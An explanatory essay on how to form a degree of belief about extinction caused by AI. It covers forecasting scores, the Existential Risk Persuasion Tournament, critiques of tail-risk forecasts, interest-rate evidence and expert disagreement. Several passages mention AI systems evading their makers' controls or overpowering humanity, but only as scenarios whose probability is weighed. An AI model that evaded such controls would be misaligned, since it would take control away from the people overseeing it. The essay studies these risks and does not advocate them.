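A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. But a well-calibrated forecaster may not be useful. Suppose it rains on 60 days out of 200. A forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but far more useful. She says 90% on 50 of the days, and it rains on 45 of them. She says 10% on the other 150, and it rains on 15.

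The Brier score shows the difference between them. It is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The first forecaster scores 0.21 and the second 0.09. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. In the version used here, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. The two rules give similar results for most forecasts but very different ones when something happens that the forecaster had almost ruled out.

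| Probability given to what happened | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.01% | 1.00 | 9.21 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by giving their real opinion. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely can expect a Brier penalty of 0.21 if they say so, and 0.30 if they exaggerate to 100%.

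A forecasting score means little unless you know how hard the questions were. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, disputed the claim that its yes-or-no forecasts about AI were "near chance". It pointed out that its Brier score of 0.207 was better than the 0.25 you would get by always saying 50% (lower is better). But someone who knew only that 29% of such events happen, and said 29% every time, would score about the same as Metaculus. The more useful part of its defence is that its forecasts robustly beat naive baselines on the same questions.

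Tournaments solve this problem by giving everyone the same questions. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, describe them as a way to find out which people, teams or algorithms are more accurate on which topics. Their team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited members of the public for a huge US-government-funded tournament on world politics and called its top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters". They scored 30–40% better than the forecasters as a whole, according to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*. The questions looked from a few weeks to several months ahead (*Forecasting forecaster accuracy*). A superforecaster's record is therefore a strong reason to trust their forecast of next spring's election, and some of the same researchers have tried to find out whether it is also a reason to trust their forecasts about the year 2100.

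### A tournament about the end of the world

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* presents the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were split almost evenly between superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They forecast alone at first and later in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other.

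The organisers knew that the format didn't suit the subject. Three months earlier, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had written in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are "misaligned" with the goal of useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and good stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find. Forecasters also can't be rewarded after the event for correctly predicting extinction. The organisers therefore paid for persuasive arguments, for accurate forecasts of nearer events, and for accurate guesses about what other participants would say. The last method, called reciprocal scoring, assumes that careful thought brings people closer to the truth, so the best way to predict other careful people's answers is to think carefully oneself.

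Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive, so a few thousand survivors in bunkers would count as an extinct humanity.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI experts only) | 0.38% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |

People sometimes quote the all-cause figures as figures for AI. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, gives 6% and 1% for extinction from any cause in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Later in the interview he gives the same numbers, from memory, as the figures for AI alone.

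The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger, and four months of argument hardly changed that. Estimates also varied widely within each group, which the medians don't show. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less, and another quarter gave 12% or more.

Different expectations about how soon very capable AI will exist could explain only part of the gap. When the organisers later asked superforecasters to suppose that human-level AI arrives by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 rose only to 1%, a third of what the AI experts gave without that assumption. The superforecasters' other answers show similar doubt that capable AI would lead to catastrophe. They thought nuclear war more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against about 2%), though they thought AI more likely to kill nearly everyone.

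### Why so few people moved

If all the participants had weighed the evidence impartially, learning that a similarly intelligent group put the risk eight times higher or lower should have changed their forecasts at least a little. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved embarrassingly wrong soon. They report in support that the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

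People who were better at guessing others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of the risk from every source. This could happen even if the lower figures are wrong, because people often guess others' opinions by starting from their own. If most people in a group think the risk is small, those who agree will guess the group's opinion more accurately.

The make-up of the groups matters too. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the experts he met were more competent than pundits, but didn't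 notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He wrote that many superforecasters suspected recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had disappointed people before.

Scott Alexander, who quotes McCluskey's account on his blog Astral Codex Ten, had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. He found the result hard to dismiss because the usual excuses for ignoring experts didn't apply. Nobody had obviously bad incentives, and half the participants specialized in handling probabilities. McCluskey's description of the arguments made Alexander less inclined to defer, and he ended up at 20–25%. He noted that he wasn't alone in not fully deferring, since the experts and the superforecasters had each seen the other's estimates and kept their own.

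Humanity's survival to 2100 would hardly settle the dispute, because that outcome is only 1.03 times as likely under the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction risk as under the experts' 3%.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI later achieved on three tests of ability (MATH for mathematics, MMLU for general knowledge and QuALITY for reading long texts) and on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians.

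| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These results favour the experts' view of AI progress. Multiplying the four probabilities in each column gives about 0.2% for the experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters, a likelihood ratio of roughly 65. This overstates the strength of the evidence because the four results aren't independent. A general speed-up in AI raises all the scores at once, so someone who underestimated it would miss four times for a single reason. The ratio for the Olympiad alone is under 4. Even a large ratio would only be evidence about how fast AI improves, and wouldn't settle whether a very capable AI would want to kill people or be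 able to.

On climate technology, both groups instead expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had expected 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. Experts who expect fast progress will look accurate whenever their technology does advance quickly, so their success on the AI questions may partly reflect a general optimism about technology.

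Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, whose average performance would have ranked at about the third percentile in the tournament.

Individual forecasters, however, were less accurate than two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't occur or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. It probably beat the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, and it didn't beat the trend rule. This is a reason for a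 reader without time to study forecasters' records to prefer a group's median forecast to that of its most famous member.

For every danger in the study, the correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risk was close to zero. The most accurate quarter of forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried than the least accurate quarter. Short-run accuracy therefore did not show whose opinion about extinction to trust, although the organisers had hoped it would.

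That could mean that forecasting skill is unrelated to judging extinction risk, or that 38 questions measure skill too roughly to reveal a modest connection. One commenter on the tournament's announcement noticed that Metaculus and some other top forecasters in Alexander's separate contests gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted to having only a handful of cases and to sharing these forecasters' worry. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

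### Can a record expose someone who exaggerates small risks?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think no forecasting record, however long, could help people judge a forecast of extinction by AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they point out that people wouldn't believe a brilliant election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year. Skill at one kind of question may not carry over to a very different one, and extinction by AI is unlike anything that anyone has successfully forecast.

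They also make a mathematical argument about tail risks, which are outcomes with a very low probability and very large consequences. It would apply even if skill did carry over. Suppose forecaster F always knows and states the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same, except that she never goes below 1%. If the true chance is one in a million, she says 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. Suppose also that the true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would have to answer about a hundred million questions before F had a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score. They conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

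The numbers are so large because G's habit changes her average score very little. It affects only one question in a hundred, and even there she is off by less than a percentage point. With the logarithmic score, F's average advantage is about 0.000025 per question, while luck makes each forecaster's score on a single question vary by about 0.3. Averaging over more questions reduces the effect of luck, but only by a factor of the square root of their number.

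Nearly all of that luck comes from their assumption, stated in passing, that F and G forecast different sets of events. If F happens to get harder questions, he can lose despite being the better forecaster. Tournaments avoid this by giving everyone the same questions. F and G then give identical answers to 99 questions in 100, and on those questions luck affects both scores equally. The calculation that follows is new and does not appear in their essay or the replies to it.

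Write ε for G's floor of 0.01, and p for an event's true probability. F and G differ only when p is below ε. With the logarithmic score,

- if the event doesn't happen, F gains about ε − p on G;
- if the event does happen, F loses ln(ε/p) to G.

Averaged over all questions, F's advantage has a mean of about ε²/4, or 0.000025. Its variance, which measures how much luck moves it, is also about ε²/4. For a 95% chance that F comes out ahead, his expected lead must be 1.645 times as large as the typical effect of luck. The number of questions N is therefore

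N ≈ 1.645² × variance / mean² = 2.7 × 4/ε² ≈ 108,000.

If the organisers ask only about unlikely events, with true probabilities ranging evenly from 0 to 1%, the mean and the variance both become ε/4, and

N ≈ 2.7 × 4/ε ≈ 1,080.

The same steps work for the Brier score.

| Design | Questions needed, logarithmic score | Questions needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, all probabilities (Narayanan and Kapoor) | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
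| Same questions, all probabilities | about 100,000 | about 80,000 |
| Same questions, all below 1% | about 1,000 | about 800 |

The last row is approximate, because only about five of the 1,000 events would happen and the result would depend on those few. But a determined organisation could ask 1,000 questions. A simpler check supports the same conclusion and doesn't need a rival forecaster. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, either they were unlucky or 1% was too high, since the chance of no events would have been only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰).

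Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still holds after the correction. Nobody appears to have a record of 1,000 resolved questions about events this unlikely. The tournament's accuracy study had 38 questions of all kinds. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) describes a standard set of questions for comparing AI systems with human forecasters. The set began with 1,000 questions, but they weren't chosen because the events were unlikely. When Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reviewed that benchmark this year, only a fraction of its questions had resolved, mostly those with the shortest time horizons.

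The smaller the probabilities a forecaster gives, the longer the record needed to check them. Showing that forecasts of 0.38% are far too high would take nearly 800 unrelated events, and showing the same for forecasts of one in 10,000 would take 30,000. Such a record would consist of events like freak storms and sudden coups. It could show that a forecaster handles small probabilities sensibly in general, but the same forecaster may still be wrong about AI.

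Karger, whose job is to collect such forecasts, also acknowledges in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains," so the tournament's numbers might be too high or too low.

### Which way do forecasters lean?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the estimates to be too high, partly because people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting as a hobby. An election can expose the bias of forecasters who always favour the sitting president, but no similar event will expose this one. The logarithmic score also penalises underestimates severely. A forecaster who says 0% and is wrong can never recover, so it's safer to give a high estimate.

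Tetlock has had to answer the opposite complaint. The abstract of his talk in the UCSB SAGE Center's *Forty Years of Forecasting Tournaments* lists the criticism that tournaments look only a short way ahead and so reward people for ignoring tail risks. That can happen under the Brier score. Suppose there are 20 unrelated events, each with a true probability of 1%. A forecaster who says 0% for all of them will beat one who says 1% whenever none occurs, which is 82% of the time. If a tournament picks its winners after one season, most of them will be people who round down. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had earned their title in contests scored this way. Whether this made them too calm about AI is unknown, but forecasters can be under pressure to understate risks as well as to overstate them.

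One argument that forecasters' estimates are inflated seems mistaken. Suppose a forecaster finds 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally plausible as the real chance of some event. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the scoring rules encourage her to report the average, 3.7%, although the middle value, 1%, might better match what people mean by her "true belief". But over many such cases, 3.7% of the events would happen, so the average isn't an exaggeration, and anyone deciding whether to insure against them needs that number.

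### A reply from a forecaster

Molly Hickman, who worked for the Forecasting Research Institute and then for Metaculus, defended numerical probabilities in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. She argues that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, but in words such as "negligible", which different readers understand differently. She also thinks short-run records are relevant to long-run forecasts, at least when the record is poor. If the pace of AI progress keeps surprising someone, perhaps nobody should trust them when they call it all hype.

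Her example of a useful forecast about a nearly unprecedented event concerns Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34%. The figure rose to 45% by 28 January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. A reader who followed the forecast would have been better prepared than one who followed the headlines. But the forecasters could watch troops gathering, and they learned the outcome within three months.

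Hickman also thinks people can tell what a forecaster expected by how much the forecast changes after an event. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, and a worried person who puts it at 10%. Then AI helps someone shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic had given such an attack a 1% chance, and now raises their estimate of the risk from AI to one in a thousand. The worried person had given the attack an 80% chance, so their estimate barely changes.

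The sceptic's numbers in this story are not quite consistent. If someone gave an observation a 1% chance, seeing it can multiply their credence in a claim by at most 100, so the sceptic's credence could rise only to one in 10,000. It counts in Hickman's favour that we can see the mistake, because nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had gone from "negligible" to "very unlikely".

She doesn't answer the point about whether skill carries over, and the later accuracy study found no link between short-run accuracy and any view of long-run risk. Her advice works better for forecasts of the steps that could lead to a catastrophe. A forecaster with a good record on AI's abilities deserves some trust about when AI will be able to do a scientist's job, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of such milestones are worth having if the milestones are well defined. They also advised anyone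 using the tournament's figures to prefer the superforecasters' to the domain experts', because past research had found domain experts less accurate. The study has weakened that advice because it found the two groups equally accurate.

### What bond prices might reveal

Financial markets combine the opinions of millions of people who lose money when they are wrong, so a market forecast about AI would be useful. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that the real interest rate, which is what lenders earn after inflation, contains one.

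People save so that they can spend later. Someone who expects to be dead in ten years has little reason to save for their retirement, and someone who expects AI to make everybody ten times richer has little reason either, because a pound will matter much less to them then. If many people held either belief, they would save less and borrow more, and lenders could charge a higher rate. In a standard textbook model,

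real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of extinction + (γ × expected growth in consumption),

where γ measures how quickly an extra pound loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1%, no chance of extinction, γ equal to 1 and growth of 2% a year, the rate is 3%. If AI is about to raise growth to 30% a year, the rate should be 31%. High rates couldn't show whether investors expected doom or riches, but low long-term rates suggest that they expect neither soon. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish drew that conclusion from the low rates they observed.

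The evidence counts much more strongly against an imminent boom than against the risk Hinton describes. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade is about 1% a year, so if every investor agreed with him, the real interest rate would rise by about one percentage point. Rates move that much for many other reasons, such as government borrowing or a change in central bank policy, so nobody could tell from a rate of 2% whether it would have been 1% without the fear of AI.

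Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to avoid this problem in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by studying short periods around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If new models made investors expect either catastrophe or explosive growth, long-term rates should have jumped. On average, rates on both government and company bonds fell and stayed lower for weeks. In their simple model, this means that investors came to expect slower growth in consumption, or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely.

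A fall in rates after a release doesn't show that investors think AI is harmless. Prices respond to the difference between what people expected and what they got, so an impressive model that fell slightly short of the rumours could lower rates even while investors' overall expectations stayed high. There were also few major releases in the two years, and other economic news arrived in the same weeks. The period ended well before the break-ins of summer 2026.

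A deeper reason to doubt that bond prices contain much information about extinction is that it is hard to profit from predicting it. A trader who thinks other investors underestimate inflation can bet against them and collect when the figures come out, but one who thinks they underestimate the risk of extinction can only bet that interest rates will rise, and that bet pays only if others become frightened while there is still time to spend the winnings. If extinction comes without warning, the trader gets nothing, and if the fear takes twenty years to spread, the bet will probably have ruined them first. They could instead borrow heavily and spend the money now, which is supposed to push rates up. But banks don't lend large sums to people who don't expect to be alive to repay them, and many of the largest owners of bonds, such as pension funds and insurers, have to hold them whatever their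 managers believe about AI.

Bond prices deserve respect as forecasts of inflation and growth because investors who misjudged either have lost money for generations. Investors have no such record on human extinction, since none has ever lost money by misjudging its likelihood.

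## Settling on a degree of belief

A non-expert who has weighed the arguments, compared the experts and looked up the forecasters' records still faces estimates of the risk from well under 1% to more than 50%, with no proven way to choose among them. In 2023 Scott Alexander and the economist Tyler Cowen disagreed about what such a person should believe. Cowen thinks nobody can foresee what AI will do, so people shouldn't let themselves be argued into fear. Alexander thinks they should still make a best guess, and that uncertainty doesn't justify a low one.

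### Cowen's agnosticism

Cowen gave his view in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-founded. He writes that hardly any American alive today has lived through truly radical technological change, and that AI is about to bring some. He argues that nobody is good at predicting the effects of such change, except in the short term. When printing began, nobody had any real idea that it would help start the scientific revolution or spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. People at the beginning of the fossil fuel era knew just as little about what was coming.

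He recommends "radical agnosticism", on which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He considers extinction by AI a distant possibility, like every other future anyone can describe. He thinks intelligent people talk themselves into fear because it is easier to destroy than to create, so a story in which everything ends is easier to tell than one in which a transformed world keeps functioning. He adds that the longer people reason about the future from a blank slate, the gloomier they get, and that they acquire an "illusion of predictability" as they do so. He is especially suspicious of "a nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories". He nevertheless supports alignment research and has funded some of it.

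### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude from "we have no idea what will happen" that "it will be fine". He tried three missing premises that might make this a good argument.

Perhaps Cowen means that things almost never wipe out humanity, so we should expect survival unless someone has strong evidence against it. Alexander asks what we would think if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would be reassured by having no idea what it was going to do.

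Counting possible outcomes is a poor way to estimate the chance of extinction, because the outcomes aren't equally likely and some are much more specific than others. If Cowen instead means that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, so its chance is about 1%, then anyone could make the starship "safer" by inventing more stories about the aliens. They might be scientists, missionaries, or traders who need uranium.

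The last possibility is to treat a danger as zero until somebody proves it. Alexander recalls doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, before anyone had done a study. In The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, Cowen says he has "never been convinced" that AI will destroy the world. A reader of Astral Codex Ten describes being "not convinced" as "null hypothesis football", because someone else could just as well assume danger until convinced of safety.

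Cowen implies a better argument than any of these. People can construct a persuasive story of doom whether or not doom is coming, so the existence of such a story has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and shouldn't raise anyone's credence in doom much. Alexander gives nearly the same reason for ignoring brilliant arguments about ancient history.

However, the argument only gives people a reason not to change their estimate of the risk. It doesn't establish what their initial estimate should be, and Cowen needs it to be low. HeGets this low estimate by calling every specific scenario unlikely, but extinction is an outcome that very many scenarios share, as is continued human control. Anyone can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without being able to predict the moves. Cowen could fairly answer that people have seen thousands of such games and have never seen a contest between humanity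 and a more capable machine.

Cowen's historical examples also support him more on some steps of the argument than on others. The first people to use fire could foresee burns, though not steel. Predicting whether a particular kind of AI system will evade its makers' controls is more like foreseeing burns, since engineers can study the systems they have. But whether an escape would end in extinction depends on how armies, governments and markets respond over many years, and his scepticism is much more convincing there.

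### Why total ignorance doesn't mean 50%

Alexander ends by proposing a rule that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it a probability of 50%, and that anyone who prefers another figure needs a specific case for it. The rule is reasonable for bloxors, because a person who doesn't know what the words mean has no reason to think the statement more likely than its denial. With AI it leads to contradictions, because people can divide the same future into different sets of outcomes and give each outcome in a set an equal probability.

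| How someone divides the future | Share for each part | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, or no catastrophe | 1/2 | 50% |
| Extinction, permanent disempowerment, or neither | 1/3 | 67% |
| Existential catastrophe, a disaster people recover from, little change, or great benefit | 1/4 | 25% |

The same problem arises with dates. Someone who gives a 50% chance to a catastrophe by 2050 and 50% to one by 2100 implies that there is no chance of one between those years. Philosophers call the rule of equal shares the principle of indifference, and have known for well over a century that its results depend on how someone describes the possibilities.

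Alexander rejects equal shares when he discusses the starship, and his own estimate was 33%, so he wasn't relying on the rule. He also doesn't need it for his main point, which is that uncertainty alone doesn't justify a low number. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify 50% or any other number either.

### Which past cases count

Most people would start by asking how often similar things have happened before. The set of past cases they use is called a reference class. Alexander gives two for AI. The first is the roughly one hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed everyone, which suggests a risk of about 0%. The second is the dozen or so times that one intelligent species gave rise to a more intelligent one, as *Homo habilis* did to *Homo erectus*. He says the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests a risk of about 100%.

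A small sample can't really support either extreme. Laplace's rule, a standard correction, adds one imaginary case of each kind before taking the proportion. The inventions then give 1/102, or about 1%, and the species give 13/14, or about 93%. But the first figure depends on how many inventions are counted. Counting 10,000 instead of 100 lowers it to about 0.01%, so the apparent risk from AI can change a hundredfold depending on whether inventions like the bicycle and the zip count as major.

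Both classes have other faults. If an earlier invention had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count inventions, so our survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. As for the species, *Homo habilis* didn't design its successors, test them or choose which ones to keep. Some early species may also have gradually evolved into later ones rather than dying out.

On his blog, Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson proposes another reference class, the three biggest transitions in human history: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. In each, he writes, large parts of the existing world grew together, and no tiny part suddenly exterminated the rest. He is therefore disappointed that so many people give high credence to a single AI system doing that. Hinton's comparison, as reported by ZME Science, supports greater concern. He can think of very few cases in which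 a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one, and he thinks we will be like three-year-olds in our relationship with AI.

The arrival of modern humans is evidence for both sides. Hanson counts it as a time of shared growth, but the Neanderthals and every other human species had disappeared by the end of it. Whether it is reassuring depends on whether AI puts us in the position of the modern humans or of the Neanderthals.

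Alexander calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis" and says that the only way to win is not to play. That seems too pessimistic, because the two classes differ in a way that people can investigate. Inventions do what their users want, while species compete for resources on their own behalf. The choice between the classes therefore depends largely on whether advanced AI systems will have goals of their own. Someone who is 90% sure that AI will remain a tool could give the 1% figure 90% of the weight and the 93% figure 10%, which comes to about 10%. Someone who is 99% sure would get about 2%. The 93% figure is surely too high for AI, so these totals are too high as well, but they show that most of the disagreement is about how much weight each class deserves.

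### Guesses, and how low a guess can go

Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these classes is good enough. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they describe two sound ways to arrive at a probability. Insurers use past cases, such as how often similar drivers have crashed. Astronomers have never seen a giant asteroid hit, but they can estimate the risk from records of thousands of small impacts and a physical theory that relates an asteroid's size to how often one that big arrives and how much damage it does. There are no past cases of extinction by AI and no such theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor call the estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

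Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is a matter of degree. No country had ever left the euro when people worried that Greece might, but Tetlock points out that a forecaster could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the classes people have tried for AI, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

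Their complaint is about public policy, where a government has to justify its figures to the people it restricts. They don't object to private decision makers using such forecasts, so an individual who knowingly guesses isn't doing anything they condemn. One of their readers also noticed that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk is also a judgement about the same unprecedented event.

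The philosopher Richard Chappell argues that even if every number is a guess, someone who is truly agnostic can't just choose a tiny one and forget about the subject. There are several reasonable-looking ways to estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe this century, including humanity's record of survival, expert opinion and the fate of earlier human species, and some of them give alarming answers. An agnostic doesn't know which is best and so has to give each of them some weight. If one approach in ten gives a risk of 10% and the others give zero, the average is 1%. To get below one in a million, the agnostic would have to give the alarming approach a weight of less than one in 100,000, which requires extreme confidence. Chappell considers anything from roughly 0.1% to 5% reasonable for all causes together and leans towards 1%, though he admits the figures are basically made up.

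A precise model helps less than one would expect. If a model puts some risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong and the real risk is 5%, the overall risk is about one in 2,000. Nearly all of that risk comes from the chance that the model is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom making this point and reply that the 1% must then be a guess, because no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong.

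Chappell's argument also has a weakness, because people can apply it to almost anything. Ed, who knew nothing about volcanoes, could have given some weight to a frightening film about Yellowstone and ended up with an estimate hundreds of times too high. The argument works only if there is good reason to give the alarming approach some weight. Many of the people who built AI take the danger seriously, which seems enough to justify a weight of 1% but may not be enough to justify 50%.

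### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers ask a more general question about what to do when you disagree with an epistemic peer, someone who has the same evidence as you and is about as good at judging it. In David Christensen's example, two friends each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. They have always been equally reliable, but this time one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks the first friend should become much less confident in $43, and about as confident in $45 as in $43.

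The friend's answer is higher-order evidence, or evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning is rather than about the question itself. Christensen insists that people must judge a peer's reliability without relying on the disputed reasoning. Otherwise the first friend could say, "She got $45, so she must be bad at sums," and dismiss anyone who disagreed.

Adam Elga defends giving a peer's opinion the same weight as one's own. If the first friend always favoured his own answer a little, and the two disagreed about a hundred bills without ever checking one, he would conclude that he is better at arithmetic just because he kept taking his own side. That is absurd, so Elga thinks the friend shouldn't favour his own answer at all.

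Thomas Kelly disagrees. If the evidence supports $43 and one friend has added up correctly, he has a better reason for his belief than the other has for hers. A rule that moves both friends to the middle treats good and bad reasoning alike. In his later work, Kelly counts the disagreement as one more piece of evidence alongside the original evidence, and someone who has reasoned well may be entitled to move less than halfway. This is hard to apply, because people who have reasoned badly usually feel that they have reasoned well.

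These positions affect experts and amateurs differently. Elga concedes that in messy disputes such as abortion, each side also thinks the other is wrong about a dozen related questions, so neither regards the other as a peer. Yudkowsky and LeCun are in that situation because they disagree about what intelligence is, how fast it will grow and whether machines will want anything. The equal weight view therefore doesn't require either to change his mind. But an amateur with no settled opinion on those related questions can't dismiss either man on those grounds. Kelly's permission to stand firm is also of little use to the amateur, except on steps in the argument they can check, such as how governments have responded to past dangers.

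### What Hinton did

In a 2024 video, Hinton says, "I actually think that the risk is more than 50%," but explains that he doesn't usually say so because other people think it is lower. He gives 10% to 20% as a figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know."

He seems to have had LeCun in mind, at least in part. Marginal Revolution's *What does Geoffrey Hinton believe about AGI existential risk?* (2023) quotes an interview in which a journalist asked him for the strongest argument against his position. "Yann thinks its rubbish," he replied. He then rejected LeCun's reasons, including the idea that a system must act on the physical world to understand it, objecting that astrophysicists study black holes without being able to act on them. So he treated LeCun's disagreement as evidence, even though he found LeCun's arguments unconvincing. In an interview transcribed by The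 Singju Post, he calls both LeCun's confidence that people will stay in control and Yudkowsky's certainty of doom extreme, and says it is very hard to estimate the probabilities in between.

He moved a long way from his own estimate. If that estimate is 50%, averaging it equally with a colleague's 0% gives 25%. To reach 10–20% by ordinary averaging, he must have given his own judgement a weight of at most 40%, or between 20% and 40% if everyone else said 0%. That is a lot of humility from someone who knows the technology so well, though he may just have picked a figure that sounded sensible.

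Someone who averages Hinton's 10–20% with LeCun's estimate of almost zero counts LeCun twice, because Hinton has already adjusted his figure to account for LeCun's view. Anyone doing their own averaging should start with Hinton's unadjusted figure of more than 50%. For most experts, nobody knows whether the published number is their private estimate or one they have already moved towards their colleagues' views.

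### Two ways to split the difference

Even a person who has decided to give two opinions equal weight must choose a way to combine them. Suppose one expert says 10% and another says 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is

(10% + 0.1%) / 2 = 5.05%.

The other common method uses odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so the combined odds are

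√(1/9 × 1/999) ≈ 0.0105, which is a probability of about 1.04%.

The same two opinions thus give either 5% or 1%. The table shows what happens if the second expert is more or less sceptical.

| First expert | Second expert | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 5.05% | 1.04% |
| 10% | One in a million | 5.0% | 0.03% |

The arithmetic mean barely changes with how sceptical the second expert is, but the geometric mean is so sensitive to this that one person's ridiculously small number can greatly lower the combined estimate.

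The arithmetic mean is right when one of the two figures is correct and nobody knows which. Suppose there are two urns with 1,000 balls each, and one contains 100 red balls while the other contains one. Someone tosses a coin to choose an urn and then draws a ball. The chance of a red ball is 5.05%, and a gambler who bet as if it were 1% would lose money on average.

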